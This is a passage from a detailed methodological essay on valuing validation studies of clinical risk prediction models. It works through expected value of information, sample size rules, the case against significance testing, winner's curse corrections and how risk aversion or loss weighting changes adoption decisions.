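For the heart attack model at the 2% threshold, a study of 1,000 patients has an expected value of sample information (EVSI) of 0.00101. Across the United States, that is equivalent to 806 more true positives a year, or 39,500 fewer false positives. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is 0.00125, or 1,004 more true positives a year, so the study would provide about 80% of the value of perfect information. Studying more than 4,000 patients would add little.

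Sadatsafavi and colleagues also describe two slower algorithms. One resamples individual patients and can imitate missing data. The other accepts posterior draws from any source, such as a meta-analysis, but its results varied by more than 30% from run to run when it used only 100 draws.

EVSI can't exceed EVPI, yet a study of 1,000 patients has an EVSI of 806 true positives a year here, while the EVPI in the earlier heart attack analysis was only 400. The difference comes from the prior, since the earlier analysis used the bootstrap and the later one used flat priors. The data don't explain it, because the counts in the 2025 article reproduce the earlier gain of 0.0020. The model missed 2 of the 43 deaths (4.7%), and the flat prior for sensitivity makes that 3 of 45 (6.7%). With so few deaths, this is enough to reduce the model's expected gain from 0.0020 to about 0.0002. The model and treating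 everyone are then almost tied, and the expected loss from not knowing which is better more than doubles. Relative EVPI rises from 1.25 to nearly 9. Anyone using such a figure to justify a study should recalculate it with at least one other reasonable prior.

### Erratic values in small samples

On average, EVPI should fall as a validation sample grows. Sadatsafavi and colleagues checked this by drawing repeated samples of 250 patients or more from the American GUSTO-I data. The average EVPI fell at thresholds of 2%, 5% and 10%, but at 1% it rose when the sample grew from 250 to 500 patients. With the Bayesian bootstrap, it rose again when the sample grew to 1,000.

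In many of the small samples, nobody with a predicted risk below 1% died. The model's sensitivity was therefore 100% in every bootstrap draw, which gave a P(useful) of 100% and an EVPI of zero. A reader would conclude that more research is pointless, even though the sample has hardly tested the model at that threshold. As the sample grows, it includes a few low-risk deaths, and the results start to show uncertainty that they should also have shown in the small samples.

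The 2025 article suggests flat priors for such extreme cases. They prevent a sensitivity of exactly 100%, but when Cruz and Korthauer repeated the simulation with them, EVPI at the 1% threshold still rose before it fell. It declined steadily only with their informative ten-patient priors, which had a mean sensitivity of 95% and a mean specificity of 5% at that threshold.

A steady decline doesn't prove that the values are right. With a mortality of about 7%, those priors imply that the model is about 0.003 worse than treating everyone. In a sample of 250 patients with no low-risk deaths, the EVPI mostly measures the disagreement between this assumption and the data, but it is still a better warning than an EVPI of zero. A hospital in this position should base the prior on what it knows about its own model and treat the EVPI as a rough guide.

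### Choosing the size of a study

Researchers usually choose the sample size of a validation study to get reasonably narrow confidence intervals. In *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models*, Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2026) propose rules for net benefit that depend on the decision instead. One is based on optimality assurance, the probability that the strategy with the highest net benefit in the new sample is truly the best. Another is based on relative EVSI, which is the expected value of sample information (EVSI) divided by the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). A value of 0.8 means that the study is expected to remove 80% of the expected loss from uncertainty.

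Sadatsafavi and colleagues use the example of the ISARIC 4C model, which predicts whether a patient in hospital with COVID-19 will deteriorate, meaning that they will need breathing support or critical care, or die. The model's developers used data from all nine health regions of the United Kingdom, but the example supposes that London had not taken part and now wanted its own validation study. The other eight regions supplied 70,349 patients, 43% of whom deteriorated. A meta-analysis of those regions provided the prior, assuming that London would differ from them no more than they differ from one another. The prior put London's prevalence of deterioration between 37% and 49%, and the model's AUC there between 0.75 and 0.78.

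The table shows how many patients each target requires. The calibration slope measures whether predictions are too extreme or not extreme enough. "90% assurance" means a 90% probability that the interval will be narrow enough, except in the last column, where it means a 90% optimality assurance at a threshold of 20%.

| Method | AUC | Observed/expected events | Calibration slope | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
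| Standard, fixed assumptions | 359 | 425 | 1,056 | 149 |
| Bayesian, expected interval width | 351 | 430 | 1,064 | Not calculated |
| Bayesian, 90% assurance | 399 | 522 | 1,181 | 306 |

Meeting all the assurance targets requires 1,181 patients, more than half of them because of the calibration slope target alone. Sadatsafavi and colleagues recommend 522 instead, because going from 522 to 1,181 would add only 8.8% in expected net benefit, and with 522 the error in the estimated calibration curve would mostly stay below 0.1.

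Like P(best), optimality assurance does not account for the size of the loss. If two strategies are almost equally good, even a huge study may not reach 90% assurance. Relative EVSI does account for the size of the loss, but it is a proportion, so it can be 80% even when the loss is trivial and the study would bring little benefit.

These calculations also assume that investigators will judge the new sample alone and ignore what they knew before. That is common practice, but it can make a small study harmful. If the hospital ignored its first 1,000 patients and used only 200 new ones, about 20 of them cases, it would on average make a worse choice than it does now. Sadatsafavi and colleagues ask whether investigators should discard the earlier evidence, since the evidence about prevalence alone was equivalent to data from 281 patients. The heart attack algorithm combines old and new data,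 so the study's expected value can't be negative.

The expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS) goes further and subtracts the cost of the study:

ENBS = *M* × EVSI − *W* × *N*

Here *M* is the number of decisions that the study will inform and *W* is the cost of one more study patient, measured in true positives. The best sample size is the one with the highest ENBS, so nobody has to pick a target such as 90%. Sadatsafavi and colleagues didn't calculate it for the COVID-19 model because *M* and *W* depend on local circumstances. For the hospital, suppose that checking one more patient's record costs $1. At $1,000 per true positive, *W* is 0.001. With 20,000 future decisions, the approximate results are:

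| New patients | EVSI per decision | Gain over 20,000 decisions | Cost in true positives | ENBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0002 | 4.3 | 1 | 3.3 |
| 2,000 | 0.0003 | 6.3 | 2 | 4.3 |
| 4,000 | 0.0004 | 7.8 | 4 | 3.8 |

A study of 2,000 to 3,000 records would be about right. If each record cost $5, none of these studies would be worth doing, because even the first 1,000 records would cost $5,000, the equivalent of 5 true positives, and gain only 4.3. The hospital should also exclude from *M* any patients it treats before the results arrive, so a slower study is worth less.

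### When the model would otherwise stay unused

All of these values depend on the assumptions that the hospital is risk-neutral and would adopt the model today if no one did a study. Sadatsafavi and colleagues state the first assumption and add that changing practice must not involve large costs the hospital can't recover. Under those conditions, uncertainty is a reason to do more research but not to delay adoption.

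Many hospitals would not adopt a model on an 80% probability. The 2026 article allows for this. If the model will stay unused without a study, the analyst should replace the highest current mean net benefit with that of the strategy that would remain in place. For a hospital that now treats everyone, this changes the results dramatically:

| If there is no study, the hospital will | Value of perfect information | Value of a study of 1,000 patients |
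|---|---|---|
| Adopt the model | 0.0005 | 0.0002 |
| Keep treating everyone | 0.0034 | 0.0032 |

Over 20,000 decisions, the same study is worth about 4 true positives to the first hospital and 63 to the second. If each true positive is worth $1,000, the second hospital could justify spending $63,000 on the study. But 0.0029 of the 0.0032 per decision is the model's expected gain, which the hospital could have without any study by adopting the model now. Only the remaining 0.0002 or so comes from the study's findings. Similarly, if American doctors would otherwise go on treating everyone, perfect information about the heart attack model is worth 0.0025 per decision, or 2,000 true positives a year instead of 400.

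Even the larger figures assume that, after the study, the hospital will choose the option with the higher expected net benefit. If it instead requires a 95% probability that the model is better, a study of another 1,000 patients has only about a one in three chance of meeting that requirement. Otherwise the model stays unused, often despite having the higher expected net benefit, so the study is worth much less than 0.0032.

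Each EVPI also applies to only one threshold. With flat priors, the heart attack model's EVPI was 0.00037 at a threshold of 1%, 0.00125 at 2%, and zero at 5% and 10%. A panel using a 2% threshold would commission a study, while a panel using 5% would see no need for one. If patients hold a range of thresholds, one study informs all their decisions, and its total value depends on how many patients hold each threshold and how much a true positive is worth to them.

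## The argument for adopting the strategy with the highest expected net benefit

Many hospitals would want more than an 80% probability of improvement before giving up a practice they know. The best-known argument against waiting for more certainty comes from health economics, where net benefit means the value of the health gained minus the costs. Claxton (1999) made it in *The irrelevance of inference*, where "inference" refers to the usual statistical tests of whether a difference could be due to chance. According to Dakin and Wordsworth's *Cost-minimisation analysis versus cost-effectiveness analysis, revisited*, Claxton considered these tests arbitrary and irrelevant to the choice of treatment. In this view, a health system should adopt the treatment with the highest expected net benefit and use the uncertainty to decide what to research next.

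In their 2023 paper on confidence intervals, Vickers and colleagues apply this reasoning to decision curves. The argument has four steps:

1. Doctors have to treat today's patients one way or another.
2. Net benefit, with any test harm subtracted, already includes everything that matters to the choice.
3. The strategy with the highest expected net benefit is therefore the best choice, however small its lead.
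4. Uncertainty about the lead can justify further study, but it can't justify choosing a strategy with a lower expected net benefit.

In their example, a statistician has to catch a train and can take either of two buses to the station. Past journeys suggest a 70% chance of arriving on time with the downtown bus and 67% with the crosstown bus. The difference is far from statistically significant (p = 0.6), and its 95% confidence interval runs from 7 percentage points worse to 13 better for the downtown bus. The statistician should still take the downtown bus, because the only alternative looks slightly worse. It would also be sensible to record the journey time for next week's decision.

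*Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?*, a blog post explaining Claxton's 1999 article, says that it is irrelevant which option is current practice, because wrongly keeping the old treatment is as bad as wrongly adopting the new one.

A Scottish infertility trial analyzed by Dakin and Wordsworth shows how relying on a significance test can lead to the worse choice. Insemination led to six more live births per 100 women than no treatment (p = 0.09), at £5,604 for each extra birth. Survey estimates of the value of a birth are £10,000 or more. An analyst who treated the nonsignificant difference as zero would recommend no treatment because it is cheaper, even though insemination has the higher expected net benefit.

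### What significance would demand of a biopsy model

Vickers and colleagues' main example is the hypothetical prostate model with the p value of 0.058. The clinic currently biopsies every man referred to it, and about 25% of them have high-grade cancer. In an external validation on 600 men, the model has an AUC of 0.76 and almost perfect calibration.

Dividing the model's gain of 0.0100 at the 10% threshold by the exchange rate of 1/9 gives 0.09, a net reduction of 9 biopsies per 100 men, or 54 among the 600 men. A model that spared 99 healthy men a biopsy but missed 5 cancers would achieve this, because each missed cancer cancels out 9 avoided biopsies. Vickers and colleagues expect most readers to call such a model clinically useful.

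A reader who insists on statistical significance would reach a different conclusion. The table shows the results for the 600 men and roughly how many men would be needed for a reasonable chance of a significant result. The last column assumes that the difference between two competing models is half the difference between the model and biopsying everyone, so detecting it requires about four times as many men.

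| Threshold | Lower end of 95% interval for the gain | p value | Men needed: model against biopsying everyone | Men needed: one model against another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Not given | Not given | Over 250,000 | Many millions |
| 7.5% | −0.008 | 0.8 | 12,000 | 50,000 |
| 10% | −0.0004 | 0.058 | 2,400 to 3,000 | 10,000 to 12,000 |
| 15% | 0.009 | 0.0052 | 600 is enough | Not given |

The figure of 12,000 is hard to reconcile with the sample. A p value of 0.8 with that interval implies an observed gain of about 0.001 at the 7.5% threshold, and confirming a gain that small would take about 70,000 men. Vickers and colleagues may have based their sample sizes on the artificial population from which they drew the 600 men. The gain at 7.5% in that population would have to be about 0.003 to give 12,000. Either way, few research groups could recruit enough men.

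With a flat prior, the model is about 97% likely to be better than biopsying everyone, and the expected losses make the case for adopting it even stronger. If the clinic adopts the model, the expected loss from choosing wrongly is about 0.00006 per man. If it keeps biopsying everyone, the expected loss is about 0.0101 per man, more than 150 times as much. The clinic would nonetheless keep its current practice if it based the decision on a significance test.

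The conventional test in effect requires a 97.5% probability that the model is better. Since 0.975/0.025 is 39, the rule treats a wrong adoption as 39 times as bad as a wrong refusal of the same size, by the same arithmetic that turns a risk threshold into an exchange rate. That ratio might be defensible for a particular decision, but the convention applies it to every decision. Gelman (2024) makes a similar objection in *(Trying to) clear up a misunderstanding about decision analysis and significance testing* and recommends weighing costs and benefits, with the uncertainty included, instead of first screening results for significance.

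The way clinical papers present a model's value still depends on significance tests. In *Pituitary volume as a permissive morphological threshold for hypothalamic-pituitary-gonadal axis activation*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined whether pituitary size on a brain scan helps predict the result of an unpleasant hormone test in 896 children referred for early or abnormal puberty. Adding pituitary size to a clinical model raised the AUC from 0.798 to 0.801. The study had only about a 5% chance of finding a gain of that size significant, the same as if the measurement added nothing. It would have needed about 25,360 children for a good chance.

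Cai and colleagues recognized that a nonsignificant result may reflect only a lack of data. But they made this test their only confirmatory comparison, classed the decision curves as exploratory, and called the added value minimal. An AUC gain of 0.003 may be worth very little. But for children who are already having the scan to rule out a tumor, the only extra burden is the time it takes to measure the gland. A risk-neutral clinic would compare that burden with the gain in net benefit, whether or not the change in AUC was significant.

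### Whether the decision can wait

A hospital can postpone changing its policy even though its doctors can't postpone decisions about the patients in front of them. Vickers and colleagues go from the doctor's decision to the hospital's when they point out that, the day after a validation study appears, a patient will arrive and a doctor will have to decide about a biopsy. That doctor could do what the clinic did the day before. Even *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?*, which defends Claxton, concedes at the end that decision-makers can always keep their money and wait for more evidence.

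A risk-neutral decision-maker would reply that waiting means choosing current practice for everyone treated in the meantime. Cruz and Korthauer don't take a side, but they accept that if the model is better, patients get worse care until the hospital adopts it. At the hospital in the running example, the expected loss from waiting is 2.9 net true positives for every 1,000 patients.

That reply works only if the hospital can learn as much after adopting the model as before. Claxton later helped to explain why it might not, in *Informing a decision framework for when NICE should recommend the use of health technologies* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2012). NICE issues guidance on which treatments Britain's National Health Service should provide. Once it approves a treatment, doctors tend to regard further randomized trials as unethical, and the manufacturer has little reason to pay for them.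 Approval can therefore help today's patients but harm later ones, who lose the evidence those trials would have produced. Claxton and colleagues conclude that NICE should sometimes restrict a treatment to research even though it expects the treatment to be cost-effective, and they call the estimate of expected cost-effectiveness only an initial step.

This means a risk-neutral decision-maker can have a good reason to wait. It does not justify a return to significance testing, because the decision-maker still compares the gains to present and future patients on one scale.

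Risk models can have the same problem. A clinic that biopsies every man learns who has cancer, which gives it the data needed to test the model. Once it adopts the model, it no longer biopsies men below the risk threshold, so it stops collecting that data and may take years to discover the cancers it has missed.

Suppose the hospital expects 2,000 patients a year for ten years and can learn the true diagnosis only of the patients it treats. If it treats everyone for one more year, it gives up an expected 5.8 net true positives. The complete data from that year would improve the decision for the other 18,000 patients by about 0.0003 net true positives each, or 5.7 in all, so waiting and adopting the model now have almost the same expected net benefit. If the hospital could get the same data while using the model, waiting would lose the 5.8 net true positives and gain nothing. It could collect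 data while using the model by giving the definitive test to a random sample of low-risk patients, though this would supply less data than treating everyone.

With the same number of patients, delaying the biopsy model by a year would lose about 20 net true positives, and even perfect information would gain later patients only about 1.

### What the scale leaves out

The net benefit shown in a published decision curve seldom includes everything that matters. In their preprint, Cruz and Korthauer suggest that estimating local costs may be beyond the scope of a validation study, so published curves often leave out the costs of installing a model, learning to use it and possibly removing it.

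These costs also undermine the claim that it doesn't matter which option is current practice. Wrongly keeping the old strategy and wrongly adopting the new one are equally bad only when switching is free. Dakin and Wordsworth acknowledge this in a footnote to their summary of Claxton, adding that the costs of adopting a treatment and of reversing that decision may require deciding about adoption and research together.

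The obvious response is to include switching costs in the expected net benefit. *Cost-effective clinical trial design* does this in a model that determines when a trial should stop recruiting. The rule maximizes the expected net benefit of running the trial and then recommending one of two treatments, after subtracting the costs of the trial and of switching. The new treatment must therefore have an expected net benefit that exceeds that of current practice by at least the cost of switching, but it does not also have to reach 95% or 97.5% certainty.

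According to Claxton and colleagues, analysts usually spread the price of equipment over its whole life, as if the buyer paid a little for each patient. This is accurate only if no one reverses the decision early. The hospital's installation cost was 0.001 per patient when spread over 20,000 patients. If a new study leads the hospital to drop the model after 4,000 patients, the cost rises to 0.005 per patient, which is more than the expected gain of 0.0029. Even a risk-neutral hospital may therefore do better to wait if it knows that results from such a study are due soon.

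Some doubts concern the scale used to measure benefit. Dakin and Wordsworth generally accept Claxton's principle, but they hesitated over a trial that gave 217 children with glue ear either a steroid nasal spray or a placebo. When they counted cures, the steroid cost £347 per extra child cured, which is good value if a cure is worth £1,000. When they counted quality-adjusted life years, the steroid was more expensive than the placebo and did slightly worse. They could be at most 65% certain that the steroid increased the chance of a cure, and they suggested that restricting it to research might be appropriate. Changing a risk model's threshold can have the same effect as changing the outcome measure. The biopsy model's observed lead shrinks from 0.010 at a threshold of 10% to about 0.001 at 7.5%, where a very small test harm would reverse the choice.

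Decision analysts often deal with this kind of doubt by finding the tipping point, the value at which the best choice changes. Vickers and colleagues cite an analysis of steroids for pregnant women with a respiratory infection who were at risk of giving birth early. The estimated risk of intensive care with steroids was 22%, and withholding them would have been the better choice only if that risk reached 32%. The analysts considered whether some groups, such as older women, might have a risk that high. They did not discuss whether a confidence interval included 32%. For the hospital's model, the tipping point is 16 missed cases per 100 instead of 12, and the doctors may know of a group of patients in whom it would miss that many.

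### The highest of many estimates

Choosing the strategy with the highest expected net benefit is good advice only if the expectations are accurate. When a hospital compares many models and picks the one that scored best, that model's score is usually due partly to chance, so it is too high on average. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

Suppose the hospital tests ten models, all with the same true net benefit as treating everyone. Each estimated gain has a standard deviation of 0.0037, as in the running example, and the errors are independent. On average, the best of the ten will appear to gain 0.0057, twice the expected gain of the model the hospital was considering. Models tested on the same patients share many of their errors, which makes the effect smaller. If the correlation between the estimates were 0.8, the best model would appear to gain about 0.0025 on average.

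Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, studied decision policies that analysts derive from data and then evaluate with a second model, which predicts what would have happened under the policy. Such evaluations reported stable gains of around 60% when the true effect was zero. Combining accurate models, random treatment assignment and split samples did not prevent this. An external validation is less exposed to this error because it uses real patients' diagnoses instead of a second model's predictions. However, it does not prevent analysts who compare several models on the same validation sample from choosing one that performed best by chance.

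A suitable prior can correct for this luck. Suppose the hospital knows from experience that the true gains of such models over treating everyone are centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.002. Combining this prior with an observed gain of 0.0057 gives an expected gain of

0.0057 × 0.002² / (0.002² + 0.0037²) ≈ 0.0013

If the model costs 0.002 per patient to run, a risk-neutral hospital should reject it because the expected gain is lower than the cost. This decision requires no significance test.

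*Meta-analysis with a single study* provides evidence that this kind of correction works. In simulated trials with a statistically significant result, the unadjusted estimates exaggerated the effect by 0.21 on average, while the Bayesian estimates understated it by only 0.01. The Bayesian 95% intervals contained the true effect 95% of the time, compared with 90% for the unadjusted ones. But over all the trials, significant or not, the Bayesian estimates slightly understated effects, by 0.06.

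A prior does this well only if it resembles the true spread of effects. The flat priors in bayesDCA do not, and they apply to each model separately, so mediocre results for nine models do not lower the estimate for the tenth. A hospital without a good basis for a prior can test the winner again on new patients and estimate its gain from the new result alone.

Vickers and colleagues use a different safeguard, which is to require good statistical evidence for a model before anyone draws its decision curve, because simulated data containing only noise can easily produce an attractive curve. They say that many statisticians would worry if most of the predictors had no significant association with the outcome, or if the interval for the AUC included 0.5. Screening models with significance tests has roughly the same effect as a skeptical prior, since it removes the models most likely to have done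 well by luck, but it doesn't shrink the estimates of those that pass.

### Whether small gains add up

According to Vickers and colleagues, requiring statistically significant gains would delay effective strategies and lead to worse outcomes "in medicine as a whole". This is an argument about many decisions taken together. Suppose 50 hospitals each have evidence like the running example's and 1,000 patients to treat. If all of them adopt their models, about 10 will have made a mistake, but the expected total gain is 145 net true positives. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of that total is about 26, so an overall loss is very unlikely. If every hospital waits for significance, most of that expected gain will be lost.

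The result depends on the errors being independent. If all 50 hospitals buy the same model, or choose their models from the same overoptimistic literature, they may all be wrong together, and the total is then no safer than a single decision.

Adopting several strategies can also yield less than the sum of their separate gains, because they draw on the same resources. Claxton and colleagues reason that because the health service has a fixed budget, an expensive new treatment displaces care that would have benefited other patients. For a risk model, the scarce resource is often staff time. The hospital's model uses 34 nursing hours per 1,000 patients, and ten similar models would use 340. Charging the time at $60 an hour is reasonable for the first model. By the tenth, the nurses may be giving up work worth much more than $60 an hour, and the cost assigned to each alert should rise accordingly.

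A hospital cannot add up the gains of models that guide the same decision. If two biopsy models each have a net benefit 0.010 higher than biopsying everyone, a clinic that already uses one gains nothing by switching to the other. Using both would help only if the combination had a higher net benefit than the model already in use.

Vickers and colleagues themselves apply the crowding-out argument to research. Because money and expertise are limited, another validation of a biopsy model means less work on, for example, new biomarkers. They also warn that people have used calls for further research to delay practical decisions, most notoriously about tobacco and pollution.

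### Reporting uncertainty without obeying it

In a 2019 editorial, which Vickers and colleagues discuss, Kerr, Marsh and Janes argued that policy makers "need some quantification of uncertainty", even if they would not let it decide the matter. They added that recommending confidence intervals does not dictate how anyone must use them. They considered intervals especially important when current policy is to treat no one, because adopting a model would then expose people to an intervention they would otherwise have avoided.

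Vickers and colleagues consider the request for some measure of uncertainty reasonable but object that no one has explained how to use the intervals. They found no example in the methodological literature in which adding an interval to a decision curve clearly improved a decision. They include their own earlier work in this criticism, since Vickers suggested in 2008 that intervals might help "where a well-accepted clinical practice would be changed" but gave no example. They worry that readers will reject a model whenever the interval includes zero, as in the biopsy example.

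That concern is justified, but withholding the interval is a poor remedy. A panel needs to know how large a loss is plausible to plan monitoring or decide whether to pay for another study, and it can judge this better from an interval for the gain than from a curve alone. Advice in the field remains divided. Hoessly (2026) still recommends showing bootstrap confidence bands or, at least, a summary of the uncertainty at chosen thresholds.

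The disagreement is narrower than it first appears, because Vickers and colleagues reject only the use of uncertainty as a veto. They accept P(best) as a way to summarize it. They also describe three situations for a cancer biopsy model that has the highest net benefit at every relevant threshold:

| 95% interval for the gain over treat all and treat none | Use the model now? | Validate it further? |
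|---|---|---|
| Above zero at all relevant thresholds | Yes | No special need |
| Extends slightly below zero | Yes | No special need |
| Includes substantial harm at some thresholds | Yes | Yes |

They give no figure for how much harm counts as substantial. The hospital's interval runs from a loss of 5 net true positives per 1,000 patients to a gain of 9, so its model probably belongs in the last row. If it followed their advice, the hospital would start using the model while collecting more data, and would accept a one in five chance that its patients would be better off under the old policy until the new data arrived.

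## How risk aversion changes the decision

Some hospitals would rather wait than accept that chance. Cruz and Korthauer explain this by treating the replacement of an established practice as a decision of its own, separate from the thousands of treatment decisions that follow from it. Replacing the practice wisely gains net true positives, but their value need not rise in proportion to their number, just as someone offered a bet may care more about losing $1,000 than about winning $1,000.

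As they describe it, risk neutrality assumes that adopting a harmful model too early is just as bad as adopting a useful one too late. A risk-averse hospital considers the early adoption worse because it can't easily reverse the spending on infrastructure and training, the work of persuading doctors, or the regulatory approvals. Patients harmed by a premature change may also suffer serious consequences.

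Cruz and Korthauer consider risk neutrality arguably right for choosing between two scores that are both in wide use, such as QRISK2 and the Framingham equations for heart disease. But they urge caution when a model would replace established practice and its P(best) is only just above 50% over a range of thresholds. For ADNEX at the 41% threshold, they think risk aversion could justify keeping the existing test. However, they don't specify a degree of risk aversion in the main article, so two hospitals could follow their advice and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

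### Four motives for caution

The textbook reason for risk aversion is diminishing utility, which means that each further gain is worth less than the one before. This is normal with money but harder to defend for patients, because the hundredth case a hospital finds matters as much as the first. Thoma (2024), in *Cost‐Effectiveness Analysis of Risky Health Interventions*, distinguishes diminishing utility from a stronger kind of risk aversion, which applies to value itself. The paper's example is a mini-golf player who values every win equally but still doesn't try to maximize the expected number of wins. Some decision theorists consider this attitude rational, and a hospital could take it too.

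Applying either kind of aversion to net benefit is tricky, because net benefit has no natural zero. Suppose a cautious hospital scores each strategy by its mean net benefit minus one standard deviation. In the usual opt-in form, the model scores 0.0564 − 0.0093, or 0.0471, and treating everyone scores 0.0535 − 0.0100, or 0.0435, so the model comes first. In the opt-out form, treating everyone scores zero and the model scores 0.056 − 0.070, or −0.014, so treating everyone comes first, even though nothing about the patients has changed. The hospital can avoid this reversal by applying its caution only to the model's gain over current practice, which differs between the two forms only in its units.

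A hospital that does so may give extra weight to losses relative to the status quo, which psychologists call loss aversion. Loss aversion fits Cruz and Korthauer's argument better than diminishing utility does, because they compare the harm of a bad replacement with the harm of a delayed improvement.

Some caution comes from distrust of the probabilities. The hospital's 80% depends on a flat prior and on future patients resembling the 1,000 in the sample. A risk-neutral hospital can account for that doubt by changing the probabilities. Suppose it fears that in everyday use the model would miss 25 cases in 100 instead of 12, which would put the model's net benefit 0.0092 below that of treating everyone. The expected gain of 0.0029 would disappear only if the hospital considered this at least about 24% likely. People who can't give such a probability sometimes judge each option by the least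 favorable assumptions they consider reasonable. The analyses of the hospital's data so far give mean gains from 0.0024 to 0.0044, depending on the prior, so if the prior were the only doubt, even this rule would favor the model.

Costs that the hospital can't recover are a reason for caution whatever its attitude to risk. Suppose installing the model costs $40,000, equivalent to 40 true positives. The hospital expects 2,000 patients a year for ten years, and a year from now a large study elsewhere will reveal the model's true gain.

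If the hospital installs the model now, it expects 5.8 net true positives in the first year. It can then use whichever strategy turns out to be better for the other 18,000 patients, which is worth 0.0034 per patient, or about 61. Subtracting the installation cost of 40 leaves 27. If the hospital waits, it gains nothing in the first year, but it pays for the installation only if the study shows a gain large enough to cover the cost. Waiting is worth about 34, so a risk-neutral hospital would wait, even though installing now has a positive expected return. If the supplier would refund the $40,000 to a hospital that dropped the model, installing it now would be the better choice, worth about 40.

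Cruz and Korthauer give irrecoverable costs as one reason for risk aversion. But a hospital that has already subtracted these costs from the expected net benefit would count them twice if it also gave losses extra weight because of them.

### How heavily losses have to count

Let *k* be the weight the hospital gives to a loss from changing its practice, relative to a gain of the same size. The average gain is 0.0034 when draws in which the model is worse count as zero, and the average loss is 0.0005 when draws in which it is better count as zero. The hospital should adopt the model if 0.0034 is greater than *k* × 0.0005, that is, if *k* is below about 7.

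If the main harm from a mistake is having to undo the change and retrain the staff, a small error may do as much damage as a large one. Suppose that any harmful adoption counts as a fixed loss, *k* times the fixed gain from any useful one. The hospital should then adopt the model if 80% is greater than *k* × 20%, so *k* has to be below 4. This version suits mistakes that someone will notice. The hospital would probably never notice a loss of 1 true positive per 10,000 patients, so it would not undo the change.

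The highest *k* at which the hospital would still adopt depends heavily on the prior and on the running cost:

| Analysis | Losses count by size | Any loss counts the same |
|---|---|---|
| Flat prior | About 7 | 4 |
| Bayesian bootstrap | About 12 | About 6 |
| Prior based on the developers' sensitivity | About 30 | About 11 |
| Flat prior, running cost of 2 per 1,000 | Just under 2 | 1.7 |

Two committee members who disagree about adoption may therefore have the same attitude to risk but different views on the developers' study. A member who gives losses ten times the weight of gains would reject the model when using the flat prior but accept it when using the developers' figures.

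Many people would find it more natural to ask for a high probability, such as 95%. With that rule the hospital would wait. If any loss counts the same, the 95% rule implies a *k* of 19, just as the conventional significance test implied 39. If losses count by size, the implied weight is much larger, because a posterior that is 95% above zero usually has only small losses in the remaining 5%. For a posterior with the shape of a normal curve, the weights are:

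| Probability required | Implied *k*, any loss counts the same | Implied *k*, losses count by size |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 28 |
| 95% | 19 | 80 |
| 97.5% | 39 | About 200 |

A hospital that follows a 95% rule effectively treats one net true positive lost by changing practice as being as bad as 80 forgone by keeping current practice. It is hard to think of a clinical reason for such a weight. A committee can choose 95% because it sounds like a scientific standard, without noticing that it has judged how much harm to some patients matters compared with harm to others. If the committee had to state *k* directly, its members could debate the number.

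A cut-off can also favor the wrong option, as Ades, Davies and colleagues (2025) show in *Treatment recommendations based on network meta-analysis*. In one of their examples, three treatments have expected benefits of 1, 2 and 3. The benefit of the weakest is almost certain, while each of the others has a standard deviation of half its mean. Ranking the treatments by their probability of doing some good therefore puts the weakest first. They also tested a cut-off rule from the GRADE Working Group, which develops methods for guideline panels, on ten sets of trials behind NICE guidelines. In three sets, the rule left out the treatment with the highest expected benefit.

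Even when *k* is stated openly, the decision can depend on what a hospital already does. Suppose two hospitals have the running example's evidence and similar patients, and both use a *k* of 10. One treats everyone and will continue. The other already uses the model and will keep it, because going back to treating everyone has a negative expected gain. They can't both be doing the best for their patients, unless switching itself has drawbacks. People may well blame a hospital more for harm that follows a change than for harm it failed to prevent, but that difference matters more to the hospital than to the patients.

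### Formal rules for cautious decisions

Ades and colleagues propose a rule of their own, loss-adjusted expected value, for choosing among treatments in a network meta-analysis. This is a method for combining trials of many treatments, including pairs that no trial has compared directly. For a new option against current practice, the rule subtracts the expected loss from the expected gain:

loss-adjusted value = E[gain] − E[max(0, −gain)]

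For the hospital's model this is 0.0029 − 0.0005, or 0.0024, so the hospital should adopt the model. The expected gain is already the average gain minus the average loss, and the rule subtracts the average loss a second time. With two options, the rule is therefore the same as setting *k* to 2. With a normal posterior, it favors the new option whenever the probability of a gain is above about 61%.

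This is a mild form of caution, but it can change a decision. With a running cost of 2 per 1,000, the model's expected gain is 0.0009 and its expected loss is about 0.0011. The loss-adjusted value is therefore just below zero, and the hospital would keep treating everyone. The rule can also reverse the ranking of two new strategies. A second model with a gain of 0.0026, measured almost exactly, would rank above the first, which has a higher expected gain but a loss-adjusted value of only 0.0024. At the 41% threshold, the published interval for ADNEX implies a positive loss-adjusted value, so this rule would favor replacing the existing test.

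In the ten NICE examples, Ades and colleagues recommended every treatment that was better than the reference treatment and close enough to the best one that patients would not notice an important difference. Adjusting for losses removed zero to three treatments from each list. It swapped the second- and third-ranked treatments for severe depression, but did not change the top-ranked treatment in any of the ten examples. Wang, Davies and colleagues consider rules for risk-neutral and risk-averse decision-makers when the outcome also includes costs, in *Decision Rules for Multi-Treatment Recommendations Based on Net Monetary Benefit*.

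Tsalatsanis and colleagues (2010) designed a regret-based method specifically for prediction models, in *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis*. They define regret as the difference between the value of what the doctor did and the value of what, in hindsight, would have been best. A doctor compares the regret of failing to treat a sick patient with the regret of treating a healthy one, and the ratio determines the risk threshold. If one missed case counts as 1 and an unnecessary treatment as *w*, the expected regret of a strategy is

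FN/*n* + *w* × FP/*n*

At the 5% threshold, expected regret is 0.012 + 0.600/19, or 0.0436, for the model and 0.900/19, or 0.0474, for treating everyone. Subtracting each from the prevalence of 0.100 gives the original net benefits of 0.0564 and 0.0526. Minimizing expected regret therefore always selects the same strategy as maximizing net benefit, as Tsalatsanis and colleagues proved. Their method changes only how doctors arrive at a threshold.

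The hospital could also compare the policies by expected regret, which is 0.0005 for adopting the model and 0.0034 for treating everyone. If it squared each regret to give more weight to large mistakes, the expected score for treating everyone would still be about nine times as bad. Regret can justify waiting only if the hospital regrets a harmful change much more than a missed opportunity of the same size, which again means choosing a high *k*. *Utility maximisation vs. regret minimization in health choice behaviour* (Buckell, 2021) describes growing evidence that some people make health choices to minimize regret. This helps predict their behavior but doesn't settle how a hospital ought to choose.

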